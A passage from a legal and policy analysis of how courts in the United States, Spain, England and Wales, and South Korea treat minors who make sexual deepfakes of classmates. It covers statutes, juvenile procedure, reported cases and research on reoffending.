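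In *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors used a 2003 statute that bans obscene images of minors even if the minors are invented. On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit held that the government could not punish Anderegg for possessing such images at home, but the charges of producing them, distributing them and sending them to a minor remain.

The government had argued that abusers could use the images to groom children, that viewing them might normalise abuse, and that banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM. It also argued that realistic fakes make it hard to prove that any picture shows a real child. The full opinion, published by LAW.co as *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), rejects each argument because the Supreme Court rejected it in 2002 and lower courts must follow that ruling. Two of the three judges added that they would welcome new guidance from the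 Supreme Court, given advances in the technology.

In November, Calvert also urged the Supreme Court to clarify the law (*Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, 2026). By early December, the Court had given no public sign that it would take the case.

Other courts have been less protective of material that comes from outside the home. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of fictional children. The two decisions are compatible because *Stanley* protects keeping obscene material at home but does not create a right to receive it.

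*Anderegg* should make little difference to students who make sexual deepfakes of classmates. The government conceded that the defendant's images showed no actual child, whereas a deepfake of a classmate shows a girl her schoolmates can identify, so a prosecutor would have no trouble proving that she is real. A defence lawyer could cite the decision to argue that the privacy of the home protects the student, but outside New Hampshire that argument would have to overcome appeals court rulings that morphed images harm real children.

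### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The Aledo case led Senator Ted Cruz of Texas to propose the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025. The Act requires online platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. It also created new crimes, which took effect immediately (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*).

The Act calls a fake intimate image a "digital forgery". Under the definition reprinted in Grand River Solutions' *Definitions* (2025), an image qualifies only if a reasonable person looking at it as a whole could not tell it from an authentic one. An obvious fake is therefore not a crime under the Act, however humiliating it is.

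When the person shown is a minor, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires proof that the defendant knowingly published the forgery through an online service and intended either to "abuse, humiliate, harass, or degrade the minor" or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors have more to prove, including that the victim did not consent and that the publication caused harm or was meant to. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the crimes involving minors have no consent requirement.

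The Act also covers images that show only nudity, which the older federal law does not. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises this because the Act drops a limit that helps keep the older law constitutional. The Act's requirement of a harmful or sexual purpose may be enough to keep it constitutional, but no appeals court appears to have decided the question.

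The reference to sexual desire also makes it harder to claim that the image was only a joke. A boy who says he meant the girl no harm may still have sent the picture to arouse his friends, which is also a crime.

The Act does not cover making an image or keeping it. It also would not cover the boy who showed a deepfake to three friends on the school bus, because he put nothing online. The Act does not define "publish", so it is unclear whether a private message to one friend counts. The two boys in Lancaster mostly traded images with each other on Discord, so a lawyer could argue that they published very few of them.

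The Act also exempts people who possess or publish a forgery of themselves, so a girl who forwards the fake to her mother as proof commits no crime under it. The older child pornography statutes have no such exception, although a prosecutor seems very unlikely to charge her.

| Federal crime when the person shown is a minor | What the image must show | Maximum prison term for an adult |
|---|---|---|
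| Distributing or receiving child pornography | Sexually explicit conduct | 20 years, with a minimum of 5 |
| Distributing a morphed image, or making one in order to distribute it | Sexually explicit conduct | 15 years, with no minimum |
| Possessing child pornography | Sexually explicit conduct | 10 years, or 20 if the child is under 12 |
| Publishing a digital forgery | Nudity or sexually explicit conduct | 3 years |
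| Threatening to publish a digital forgery | Nudity or sexually explicit conduct | 30 months |

The minimum sentences here are for a first offence. A federal prosecutor who charges someone with sending a morphed image can choose between a crime with a five-year minimum and one with no minimum. The most serious federal crime in this area, producing child pornography, has a 15-year minimum, but it requires the offender to have used a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, so it has much the same gap for fakes as the old California law.

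Students are unlikely to face these charges because the government can bring a case against someone under 18 in federal court only in limited circumstances, such as when the state courts cannot or will not take it.

James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He used more than 100 AI models to create over 700 images for a website devoted to CSAM, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, WHIO-TV reported. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years. His devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

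The sentence shows little about what the Act adds, because the obscenity charge alone can bring 20 years in prison. It shows even less about how courts would treat a student, and no case against a minor under the Act appeared to be public by early December 2026.

### The new state laws

Most cases against students therefore depend on state law, which has changed quickly. By August 2024, 18 states had extended their child pornography laws to digitally generated images. By August 2025, according to the campaign group Enough Abuse, 45 states had made AI-generated or computer-edited child sexual abuse material a crime. The two counts may use different criteria, but that is very unlikely to explain the whole increase.

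Pfefferkorn found that many of the new laws dealt with morphed images of real children, which some states had never covered. Legislators and their staff told her their bills had met little opposition. Some described prosecutors who could not bring charges, and others had heard from constituents whose daughters appeared in deepfake nudes.

Louisiana has two relevant laws, but they may not cover everything a student might do. A 2023 statute punishes anyone who knowingly creates or possesses a deepfake of a minor engaged in sexual conduct, and adults face five to 20 years at hard labour. A 2024 statute punishes anyone who disseminates or sells an AI-made image of a nude or partly nude person without authority, but only if they act with malice or intend to coerce, harass or intimidate. Virginia's law has a similar requirement.

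The charges in the Sixth Ward case match the 2024 statute. State senator Patrick Connick, who wrote the statute, told the Associated Press that he believed the case was the first under it. The statute applies to victims of any age, which helps explain why detectives could charge one boy with ten counts of the same offence for images of eight girls and two adults. It also does not require proof of who made the pictures, which the authorities have never publicly established.

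However, the prosecutor must prove why the boys shared the images. The 2023 statute doesn't require this, but it covers only "sexual conduct", so a lawyer could argue that a plain nude falls outside it. If a court agreed, a Louisiana student who made a fake nude of a classmate and kept it to himself might break neither law.

A sentence of five to 20 years at hard labour is clearly meant for adults. Some of the legislators and aides Pfefferkorn interviewed admitted that they had not really considered children who offend when they wrote their bills, and were unsure what should happen to them. One regarded such incidents as cyberbullying, while another thought that children who commit an adult crime should face criminal punishment. She interviewed only four people in this group, but their account fits the statutes, few of which distinguish a 13-year-old with a nudify app from a man like Strahler.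 In most states, police, prosecutors and juvenile court judges therefore have to make that distinction in each case.

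## What happens to the makers in American juvenile courts?

Since December 2023, police in at least nine states have accused minors of crimes for making or sharing sexual deepfakes, and many of the charges are felonies. The two boys in Lancaster received six months' probation at a public hearing. The public can't follow most other cases past the arrest, because juvenile courts usually hold private hearings and keep their records confidential.

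### From a tip to a petition

Police usually hear about a sexual deepfake from a school or a parent, but some cases start with a report from a technology company. In October 2026, deputies in Parker County, Texas, accused a 16-year-old after TikTok sent information to NCMEC, the non-profit that runs the national tipline, according to CBS News' *North Texas teen accused of possessing, uploading AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). A tip to NCMEC also led police to a 17-year-old in Montgomery Township, New Jersey, who allegedly made images of classmates outside school, according to Eustice's *Teen charged in Montgomery Township AI deepfake case involving classmates* (2026).

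Police do not have to refer a case to juvenile court. In Issaquah they decided not to press charges, according to WIRED's *Florida Middle Schoolers Arrested for Allegedly Creating Deepfake Nudes of Classmates* (2024). If police do refer a case, an intake officer, often a probation officer, reads the file and usually talks to the student and the parents. The officer or a prosecutor then drops the case, diverts it, or files a petition, the document that formally accuses a minor of an offence.

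Diversion normally takes the form of an agreement. When the State Attorney's Office for Florida's 20th circuit diverted four minors over an online conversation about alleged threats, it said the sanctions could include community service, a curfew or limits on internet use, and that a minor who broke the terms would go back to the juvenile court. The office had discussed the plan with the victim's family, who agreed to it.

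Diversion happens before any hearing and leaves little information that reporters can find. No diversion in a school deepfake case appears to be public, though some have probably taken place. The known cases were therefore likely treated more harshly than the typical one.

### Detention

Most minors wait for their hearing at home, but a court can order detention if it believes a minor may not appear or may endanger others. *Parents* (Littlehales, 2026), a report for the North Carolina broadcaster WRAL, describes a teenager in Knightdale who faces several charges of sexual exploitation of a minor. Police said a secured custody order, the state's term for an order to hold a minor, was dated 18 June 2026. *Henderson Student Accused Of Creating Nude Images* (Adams, 2026) reports that a middle-school student in Henderson, Kentucky, was in a juvenile detention centre in September 2026 after officers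 found images of two minors on a device.

Neither police force explained publicly why detention was necessary. If a judge feared that a student with a phone could make more images within minutes, restricting the student's devices would reduce much of that risk.

### Adjudication, disposition and adult court

A student can admit the offence, as both boys in Lancaster did, or contest it. The Supreme Court held in *In re Gault* (1967) that accused minors have the right to a lawyer, to remain silent and to question witnesses. *In re Winship* (1970) added the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A 14-year-old can therefore rely on gaps in the criminal statutes as much as an adult can.

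After an adjudication, a probation officer usually writes a report to help the judge choose a disposition. Judges usually order probation, and they can add counselling, community service or restitution. In serious cases, they can send the student to a residential facility. Police and courts can generally see the record until a judge seals or expunges it.

Some students are too old for juvenile court. Police in Pensacola, Florida, investigated an 18-year-old high school student in October 2024 for possessing child pornography, according to Newsradio 92.3's *PPD Investigating Teen Accused of Making 'Deepfake' Images of Teen Girls* (2024). Another student had seen the pictures on his phone and warned the girls. Because the suspect was 18, he had no access to juvenile court, although a classmate a few months younger would have.

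A 17-year-old in Tennessee accused of making 28 images of girls in his classes was a week from turning 18 when reports emerged that his case was moving to adult court. CafeMom's *17-Year-Old Tennessee Boy Allegedly Used AI To Create 28 Pornographic Images*, which relied on local television, gave a possible sentence of eight to 12 years without parole for each felony. A conviction would also put him on the sex offender registry for life.

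### When a minor has to register

A sex offender registry is a police list of people who have committed sexual offences, and states publish much of it. Youth Today explains that under the federal Adam Walsh Act of 2006, minors on a registry must register wherever they live, work or go to school, and appear in person at least once a year.

The Act requires registration after a juvenile adjudication only if the minor was at least 14 and the offence was about as serious as aggravated sexual abuse, which mainly means a sexual act by force or serious threat. Making a sexual deepfake falls far short of that. But states can require registration in more cases, and the federal limit does not protect minors convicted in adult court. A maker's risk of registration therefore depends mostly on the state and on whether the case stays in juvenile court. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down mandatory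 lifetime registration for juveniles in 2014 because the law presumed that they were likely to reoffend.

### Charges and results so far

The first arrests in the United States over AI-made nudes of classmates appear to have been in Miami in December 2023. Two boys, aged 13 and 14, allegedly used an app to make the images of boys and girls aged 12 and 13, and shared them with each other. Their school suspended them for ten days. Police arrested them 16 days after receiving a report.

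NBC Miami's *Miami-Dade students facing charges for allegedly using AI to create nude pics* reports the charge as promoting altered sexual depictions without consent, a third-degree felony. At the time, Florida's revenge porn law treated sharing a real nude as a misdemeanour. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor and leader of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, told WIRED she found it strange that fakes carried heavier penalties than real photographs.

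Prosecutors also count offences in different ways. In Urbana, Ohio, a 14-year-old allegedly altered photographs of at least 24 students, and prosecutors treat each picture as a separate felony under a law that took effect in September 2025 (Peak of Ohio, *Urbana teen faces multiple felony charges for AI-manipulated images of classmates*). Police in Brownsville, Texas, charged a minor with ten counts under the state's deepfake law (KRGV, *Brownsville juvenile charged after using AI to create sexually explicit images*). Because a nudify tool makes each picture in seconds, a long list of counts may reflect the speed of the software more than the maker's persistence. Counting victims, as prosecutors did for the main charge in Lancaster, measures the harm better.

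Some reports give few details. Marocco (2026), in *Parker County 16-year-old charged with using AI*, describes the children in the Texas images as younger than the accused, so they may not have been classmates. WBAP's *Parker County Teen Accused Of Using AI To Create Nude Images* (2026) reports three felony allegations. In Alabama, Matteson's *Marshall County DA speaks out on students using AI* reports that the district attorney's office spoke publicly about the number of recent claims that students had made AI nudes of their peers. The outcomes of individual cases are not public.

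The fullest account of a recent North Carolina case comes from two mothers in Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026). They said two boys at Marvin Ridge Middle School had made the images from a photograph from the end of softball season.

| Place and date | Age of accused | Charge or allegation | Known result by early December 2026 | Source |
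|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Florida, December 2023 | 13 and 14 | Promoting altered sexual depictions without consent, a felony | Ten-day school suspensions; court result not public | WIRED; NBC Miami |
| Pensacola, Florida, October 2024 | 18 | Police investigation into possession of child pornography | Not public; an adult case | Newsradio 92.3 |
| Montgomery Township, New Jersey, April 2026 | 17 | CSAM offences | Not public; pending when reported | Eustice |
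| Urbana, Ohio, spring 2026 | 14 | One felony for each picture | Left the school; hearing set for 8 May, result not public | Peak of Ohio |
| Knightdale, North Carolina, June 2026 | Minor, exact age not public | Several charges of sexual exploitation of a minor | Custody order; pending when reported in July | Littlehales |
| Marvin Ridge, North Carolina, reported November 2026 | Two classmates of girls aged 13 and 14 | Second-degree sexual exploitation of a minor | Hearing due in late November, result not public | Focal News |
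| Henderson, Kentucky, September 2026 | Middle-school student | Charges including distribution of explicit images | In detention; pending when reported | Adams |
| Parker County, Texas, October 2026 | 16 | Three felony allegations | Pending when reported | WBAP; Marocco; CBS News |
| Brownsville, Texas, arrest on 27 May | Minor, exact age not public | Ten counts of producing or distributing sexual deepfakes | Not public | KRGV |
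| Marshall County, Alabama, October 2026 | Students, ages not public | Claims that students made AI nudes of peers | No individual charge or result public | Matteson |
| Tennessee | 17 | Felonies over 28 images | Moving to adult court; result not public | CafeMom |

None of these cases has a publicly known outcome. Even the Miami boys, whose arrests made national news three years ago, may have received probation, diversion or no penalty. The charges are therefore a poor guide to what happens to makers, and reporters cannot easily find out more. In Knightdale, a town spokesperson cited state law in refusing to release more information.

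The table does not show how often makers end up in court either. In 2025, Pfefferkorn judged that criminal charges were rare. Most of the cases in the table came after that, but they are still few compared with the number of American schools that have probably dealt with a sexual deepfake.

### What makers understand

The dispute over punishment depends partly on what makers thought they were doing. People described motives to Pfefferkorn that ranged from a joke to sextortion. Several of these people argued that adolescents cannot fully foresee the damage, and that what they do on a screen can feel less real to them than what they do face to face. Some makers may also assume that an app is legal because an app store sells it.

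Most respondents to Thorn's survey thought that making such an image was illegal, which casts doubt on that last explanation. But a boy can know this and still not realize that a girl will change schools because of it.

Some conduct looks deliberate. The first-year student who allegedly paid for an app to make images of five girls told a friend that it was "Worth every penny", according to 404 Media. The boys in Lancaster continued for months after the school questioned one of them. A prosecutor would reasonably see both cases as different from that of a 13-year-old who tries an app once. But a boy who wanted to impress his friends would also boast, so the boast doesn't prove that he understood the harm.

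The evidence about motives is mostly second-hand. Pfefferkorn's interviewees included police officers, academics, company staff and two victims, but no students who had made images. Thorn did survey makers, but found only 24.

### The case against felony charges

Pfefferkorn wrote in Scientific American in 2024 that the Miami arrests should be the last of their kind. She argued that the juvenile justice system does lasting damage to young people, which is especially hard to justify for early adolescents, whose moral reasoning is still developing. In her later Stanford brief, she added that the United States already locks up young people at higher rates than other countries. She does not want schools to excuse the makers, and she mentions expulsion and civil lawsuits among the alternatives. She is most hopeful about restorative justice, in which the accused student hears from the victim, accepts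 responsibility and tries to repair the harm.

A discussion circle can help only if the girl wants to take part. Many victims never want to see the boy again, and a school that presses them into a circle would be asking them to do more work for his benefit. A willing victim, though, might get an apology, which neither boy in the Lancaster case gave in court.

Severe laws can also mean that the maker faces no consequence and learns nothing. Lindsay Hawthorne of the campaign group Enough Abuse told The Markup in *Kids are making deepfakes of each other, and laws aren't keeping up* that most prosecutors who must choose between an adult penalty and dropping the case will drop it. She also warned that when charges depend on a prosecutor's discretion, they fall disproportionately on young people of colour and LGBTQ+ youth. Hawthorne offered no figures on deepfake cases, and the closed records would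 make such a pattern hard to detect.

### The case for prosecution

Victims and their parents focus first on the harm. Fortune (2026) reported that the boys in Lancaster had taken some of the source images from FaceTime calls, so some girls learned that images from their private conversations had been used. In a statement carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, called the conduct a "weaponization of technology" that affects students' mental health across the country.

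A light response also harms victims, who may have to sit in class with the maker. After the ten-day suspensions in Miami, several parents urged the school to expel the makers, and one mother said the girls did not feel comfortable in the same hallways as the boys. In the Marvin Ridge case, an officer told the mothers that one boy had deleted the image from his phone. They replied that this did not undo what he had done, and they were right, because nobody can prove that no other copies of a shared picture exist.

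Supporters of prosecution also point to deterrence. In a 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, people who had committed image-based sexual abuse named the threat of jail as one of the strongest deterrents, The Markup reports. Their accounts of what would have stopped them are hard to verify, and the survey predates nudify tools. Franks, who leads the initiative, supports criminal penalties for sharing fakes but does not want courts to lock up offenders, especially minors.

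Police involvement has practical advantages apart from any deterrent effect. Officers with a warrant can find images that a school cannot, as they did in Louisiana, and a court can enforce an order to stay away from the victim. Neither requires a felony adjudication. A prosecutor could investigate fully, file a misdemeanour or divert the case, and keep the threat of a petition in reserve.

The Lancaster outcome fit few of the arguments on either side. Pfefferkorn wants young adolescents to avoid the felony label, but each boy admitted 59 felonies. Each then received the kind of order that many victims considered too light. A lesser charge with longer supervision and required treatment might have served both the boys and the girls better.

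### Does a tougher response prevent reoffending?

No study has followed students who made sexual deepfakes to see whether they did it again. The closest evidence is about juvenile offenders in general and adolescents who committed other sexual offences.

For juvenile offending in general, the best evidence favours diversion. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) combined 29 controlled trials involving about 7,300 young people. Formal processing did not reduce later offending, and on average slightly increased it. The trials mostly involved less serious offences, and few if any involved sexual ones.

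Creemers et al. (2022), in *Ramping up detention of young serious offenders*, review research that suggests incarcerating young people has no effect on their later crime or slightly increases it. They note that researchers have rarely studied young people convicted of severe violent or sexual offences, so the finding may not hold for that group.

Adolescents who commit sexual offences seldom face a second sexual charge. Caldwell's 2016 *Quantifying the Decline in Juvenile Sexual Recidivism Rates* pooled 106 studies of 33,783 young offenders. The average rate of sexual reoffending was about 5 per cent over roughly five years, according to *Sex offender registration and notification act with adolescents*. Older reviews in *Recidivism of Juveniles Who Commit Sexual Offenses* found rates of 7 and 13 per cent, and one of them found that 43 per cent reoffended in some way. A court that wants to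 prevent future crime should therefore worry at least as much about the student's general behaviour as about another sexual offence.

These rates count only offences that came to official attention. A student who makes another deepfake and keeps it on a phone will probably not appear in them, so the true rate for makers could be considerably higher than 5 per cent. It could also be lower, since many of the young people in the studies had committed physical assaults and may have had deeper problems.

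The low rate limits what a registry can achieve. If 5 in 100 young offenders would commit another known sexual offence, a registry that halved the rate would prevent two or three offences for every 100 minors listed, but all 100 would bear the consequences. Actual registries seem to achieve less. *Registration and Notification of Juveniles Who Commit Sexual Offenses*, a review by the SMART Office, the Justice Department office that oversees registration, describes a study of 1,275 juveniles in South Carolina over an average of nine years. Registration did not significantly reduce sexual reoffending. Registered juveniles faced more new charges for non-violent, non-sexual offences, possibly because police watched them more closely.

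A single study of that size could miss a modest benefit, but other studies have had similar results. Letourneau, Sandler and colleagues (2018), in *Juvenile Registration and Notification Policy Effects*, examined six states and found that registering juveniles was not associated with fewer first-time sexual offences in any of them. This weakens the argument that a frightening penalty will deter students who have never offended. Letourneau, a specialist in preventing child sexual abuse at Johns Hopkins University, also told Maryland legislators in 2025 that a longer registry would not improve safety, and warned that it would expose more children to sexual assault and suicide attempts.

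The evidence for treatment is more promising but weaker. Carpentier and Proulx (2021), in *Recidivism Rates of Treated, Non-Treated and Dropout Adolescent Who Have Sexually Offended*, followed for an average of nearly eight years 327 adolescents who had committed physical sexual assaults. The 62 who completed cognitive-behavioural therapy had almost half the rate of violent reoffending, including sexual violence, of a comparison group. The researchers did not assign treatment at random, and adolescents who finish therapy may be more motivated or have more help at home, which would explain some of the difference.

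### Counselling laws and sexting laws

A few states' new laws include provisions for young offenders. According to The Markup, a South Carolina law on AI-made CSAM sends minors with no related record to family court and recommends counselling as part of the adjudication, so the counselling follows a finding against the minor rather than replacing one. Massachusetts, whose deepfake ban took effect in 2024, directs adolescents who break it to an education programme about the law and the effects of sexting.

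A 2025 Florida law grades offences by the offender's motive and record. Sharing intimate images to harass a victim is a misdemeanour the first time and a felony after that, while selling them is a felony from the first offence. A student who sends a picture to embarrass a classmate would benefit from this grading if prosecutors chose this law over the state's harsher one on altered images.

Other laws set high minimum sentences without mentioning age. The Markup reports that Louisiana's five-year minimum applies to offenders of any age. A juvenile court normally issues its own order rather than an adult sentence, so the minimum matters mainly if a case moves to adult court.

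Many states also have sexting laws, passed from about 2009 onward so that teenagers who exchanged nude pictures of themselves would not face child pornography charges. These laws typically impose a small penalty or an education course. Whether they cover a deepfake depends on their wording. A law about pictures that minors take of themselves does not cover a fake made by a classmate, and a law about sending pictures does not cover making them.

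Florida's sexting statute covers a minor who sends another minor a photograph or video of any person that depicts nudity. A first violation is not a crime, and the minor can settle it with eight hours of community service or a $60 penalty. A lawyer could argue that the statute covers a nudified photograph. But the Miami boys, who allegedly shared their pictures with each other, faced a felony that carries up to five years in prison for an adult.

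Prosecutors can be lenient without a special law. In a case involving real pictures rather than deepfakes, police in Pembroke Pines, Florida, arrested three 13-year-olds over an Instagram account that encouraged its 500 followers to post nude pictures of minors. The local prosecutor sent them to therapy and community service through a diversion programme that usually takes three to six months, according to the Associated Press' *Juveniles to get therapy for child porn Instagram account*.

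## How do other countries handle it?

Indicator's map shows school incidents in 28 countries, but the consequences for the students who made the deepfakes are public in only a few. A juvenile court in Spain gave 15 boys a year of supervised release with compulsory classes. Police in England and Wales can record the crime and close the case without punishing anyone. South Korea seems to have arrested more teenagers for sexual deepfakes than any other country, and in 2026 a court there sent one to prison.

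### Spain

In August and September 2023, boys in Almendralejo, a town of 30,000 people in south-west Spain, made sexual deepfakes of 20 girls aged 11 to 15. They copied photographs from the girls' social media profiles and shared the deepfakes in two WhatsApp groups. *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (Sánchez Benítez, 2025), a criminal lawyer's commentary on the judgment in the case, reports that one girl swore to her parents that she had done nothing. A mother quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Spain* said many girls had suffered in silence because they were "afraid to tell and be blamed for it".

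The police file ran to 200 pages, with about 20 complaints from families, but prosecutors still had to consider whether the boys had committed a crime, El Cronista reported at the time. Spain already punished people who spread intimate pictures without consent, but that offence protects privacy. Sánchez Benítez argues that it does not fit a deepfake, because an invented body reveals nothing private about the girl. Another possible charge was criminal insult, an offence against a person's honour that usually brings only a fine.

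The prosecution ended up with two offences, degrading treatment, on the ground that the images had humiliated the girls, and distributing child pornography. Spain's definition of child pornography includes "realistic images" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, or of a minor's sexual organs if the purpose is mainly sexual. The picture only has to look real, so the definition avoids the problem that freed the father in California's *Gerber* case.

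On 20 June 2024 the juvenile court in Badajoz found the 15 boys responsible for 20 offences of each kind, one for every girl. It ordered a year of supervised release for each boy, including sex education, lessons on equality and responsible technology use, and help with any problems the court's specialists had found in his case. The police wiped the boys' phones and returned them. The boys had to pay the court costs, but the judgment contains no order to compensate the girls, and Sánchez Benítez could not establish whether the families had given up their claims or meant to pursue them elsewhere.

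The boys had agreed to the outcome, as the two in Lancaster later did, so no Spanish judge had to hear arguments about whether the offences fitted their conduct. The order was not unusually lenient. Across all offences, Spanish juvenile courts ordered supervised release 9,947 times and closed or semi-open detention 2,750 times, according to a table published by Región de Murcia (2023).

Spanish courts cannot try anyone who was under 14 at the time of the offence. Those cases go to child protection services, which can require the child to attend a course. Díaz-Maroto, an emeritus professor of criminal law in Madrid, distinguishes these children from 14- to 17-year-olds, who are subject to juvenile measures.

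Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also fined one of the Almendralejo boys 2,000 euros, reduced to 1,200 because he admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. It opened its investigation in September 2023 and announced the fine two years later. Spanish media called it the first fine of its kind in Europe, according to The Star's *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors* (2025).

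Under the EU's data protection law, a recognisable face is personal data, and anyone who decides to spread a picture of it is responsible for that use. The use is unlawful unless the person pictured consented or another listed justification applies. Nobody has to show that the picture is indecent or that the body is real. The boy who was fined had already gone through the juvenile court for the same images, and Sánchez Benítez suspects that the fine broke the rule against punishing a person twice for the same conduct.

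The authority treated a younger boy more leniently. In October 2023 a mother complained that a boy about her daughter's age had shared a fake nude of the girl, made from a picture in her Instagram story. A friend had warned the girl with a screenshot the same day. According to AEPD's *Resolución de procedimiento de apercibimiento*, the authority asked the phone company who owned the number and learned four months after the complaint that it belonged to an adult, who then said the user was their 13-year-old son. The authority searched the internet for the image in May 2024 and found nothing. It did not open formal proceedings until April 2025, when the boy was about 15.

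The authority gave the 13-year-old boy a warning, which under Spanish law corrects conduct without counting as a punishment. It reasoned that at his age he might not have fully understood that he was breaking the law, but that he needed to learn how serious it was. It sent the decision to his parent. EU data protection law exempts purely personal or household activity, so the family could perhaps have argued that the law didn't cover a message to friends, but they did not reply.

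This route can apply to a child too young for any criminal court, and it requires little more than a screenshot and a phone number. It is also far too slow to help a girl who has to go to school the next morning. The published records contain very little about what the schools in either case did.

A government bill that reached Congress in March 2025 would create a specific deepfake offence. It would punish spreading or showing a realistic fake of a person in a sexual or seriously degrading situation, with one to two years in prison for adults. Prosecutors would have to prove that the offender meant to attack the victim's moral integrity, so a student could again argue that it was a joke. The offence would not cover making or keeping an image, although the child pornography law could still apply if the image shows a minor. Sánchez Benítez considers the new offence unnecessary because the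 law against degrading treatment already covers the conduct and carries the same two-year maximum. He thinks the main benefit would be symbolic.

One in five young people in Spain say someone spread AI nudes of them while they were minors, according to a government report (La Moncloa, 2026). That figure is probably too high. UNICEF's highest national rate was one in 25 for a single year. The Spanish figure covers a whole childhood, which explains some of the difference, but AI tools that need only one photograph have existed for just a few years.

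### England and Wales

English law has covered "pseudo-photographs" of children since 1994, when Parliament added them to the Protection of Children Act 1978. A pseudo-photograph is any image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. The law treats it as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it gives, even if some of the physical features are an adult's. It is therefore no defence that a computer generated the girl's body.

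Making, showing and distributing such an image are all offences under the Act, and a separate 1988 law covers possession. The image only has to be "indecent", which a jury decides by ordinary standards of propriety, so a plain nude can qualify. In England, the boy who made a fake on Sunday and showed it to three friends on the bus would have committed two offences, one by making the image and one by showing it. In several American states it is hard to say which crime he committed, if any.

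The image has to look like a photograph. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the High Court quashed the conviction of a man who had taped part of one picture over another, because the result did not look like a single photograph. The Florida Sunday school teacher who used cut-out heads might have avoided conviction for the same reason. Someone using a modern nudify tool would not, because its output does look like a photograph.

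Because the law is this broad and the age of criminal responsibility is 10, a primary school pupil could in theory be prosecuted for an offence that carries up to ten years in prison for an adult. Whether that happens depends on the police and prosecutors, whose present approach grew out of a case that didn't involve a deepfake. In 2015 the BBC reported that police in the north of England had recorded a 14-year-old boy as the suspect in a crime of making and distributing indecent images, after he sent a naked picture of himself to a girl at his school and she passed it on. Police did not charge him, but the record could have come up years later if he applied to work with children.

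In January 2016 the Home Office introduced outcome 21, which lets police close such cases by recording that a crime took place but that formal action against the suspect would not be in the public interest. The record stays on the police system, and a chief officer can still disclose it in an enhanced background check, though this is meant to be unlikely. Outcome 22, added later, is for cases in which the child has taken part in an educational or diversionary activity.

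Outcome 21 suits teenagers who exchange their own pictures. Under police guidance, it is only for cases without aggravating features such as malice, exploitation or wide sharing. A case in which a boy secretly makes a fake nude of a classmate and passes it round the year group would often have at least one of these. The options for dealing with him include a community resolution, which is an informal agreement with the police, or a formal youth caution, which can carry conditions. If he goes to a youth court and pleads guilty to a first offence, he will usually receive a referral order, which requires him to agree a programme of three to 12 months with a panel of trained volunteers and a youth justice worker.

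Someone under 18 who makes a sexual deepfake goes on the sex offenders register for this offence only if a court sentences them to at least 12 months in custody. By contrast, the 17-year-old in Tennessee would have to register for life if convicted in adult court.

The national crime figures do not separate fakes of classmates from other indecent images of children, so nobody can say how often police choose each route. In a police analysis of 2022 data for England and Wales, just over half of child sexual abuse offences involved a suspect aged 10 to 17.

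Schools in England have clearer instructions than American ones. The statutory guidance, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, requires every school to have a designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff who takes over any report of abuse, including abuse by other pupils. Government-backed advice on nude images, revised in 2024, explicitly covers AI-generated ones. It tells staff not to view, copy, forward or delete the picture, and to inform the safeguarding lead at once. The lead then decides with colleagues whether to call the police or children's services. Some cases require immediate referral, for example if an adult is involved, someone used coercion or blackmail, or a child in the picture is under 13.

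English schools follow the same procedure for fakes as for real images, which leaves little room for the argument in Issaquah over whether a fake has to be reported. Heads also have a statutory power to discipline pupils, within reason, for what they do off the premises, which can cover a fake made at home. School staff may search for and confiscate a phone without a warrant, and if they suspect it holds an indecent image of a child, they are supposed to hand it to the police without looking through it. Under these rules, staff at Sixth Ward could have taken the boy's phone before he got on the bus.

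In a 2025 Teacher Tapp poll of 4,300 secondary teachers in England for The Guardian, about one in ten knew of pupils at their school who had made sexually explicit deepfake videos in the previous school year. Three-quarters of those incidents involved children aged 14 or under. Several teachers at one school may have described the same incident, so the share of schools affected could be higher or lower than one in ten.

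The 1978 Act does not cover images of 18-year-olds, who may still be in their last year of school. A law that took effect in January 2024 made it an offence to share an intimate image of anyone without consent, including one that only "appears to show" the person. In 2025, Parliament also made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult.

### South Korea

In August 2024, South Korean journalists and internet users exposed a network of chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram where members traded sexual deepfakes of people they knew. Many rooms were each devoted to a single school or university. Members supplied photographs of classmates, teachers or sisters, and others helped turn them into fake nudes.

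Lists of schools supposedly affected spread within days, and girls across the country deleted their photos from social media. The scale of the problem was hard to judge at first. In a quick survey by the teachers' union, 517 people reported being victims, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jeon-gyo-jo, 517 Victims of 'School Deepfake'... Relevant Ministries Take Emergency Measures*. But that total includes people who had only received threats, and just 16 teachers and 13 students had confirmed an image themselves. Some of the threats probably came from people who had made no images and were exploiting the panic.

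Most of the suspects South Korean police identified in deepfake sex crimes in 2024 were teenagers. Between January and late September, police received 812 reports of these crimes, 367 of them in the four weeks after they announced a crackdown on 28 August. They caught 387 suspects, 80 per cent of them teenagers (The Korea Times, *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers*, 2024). A separate police count for 2024 lists 251 teenagers among 318 people accused, or 79 per cent (Yoon, *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*, 2025). Korean statistics define teenagers as people aged 10 to 19, so the group includes some adults.

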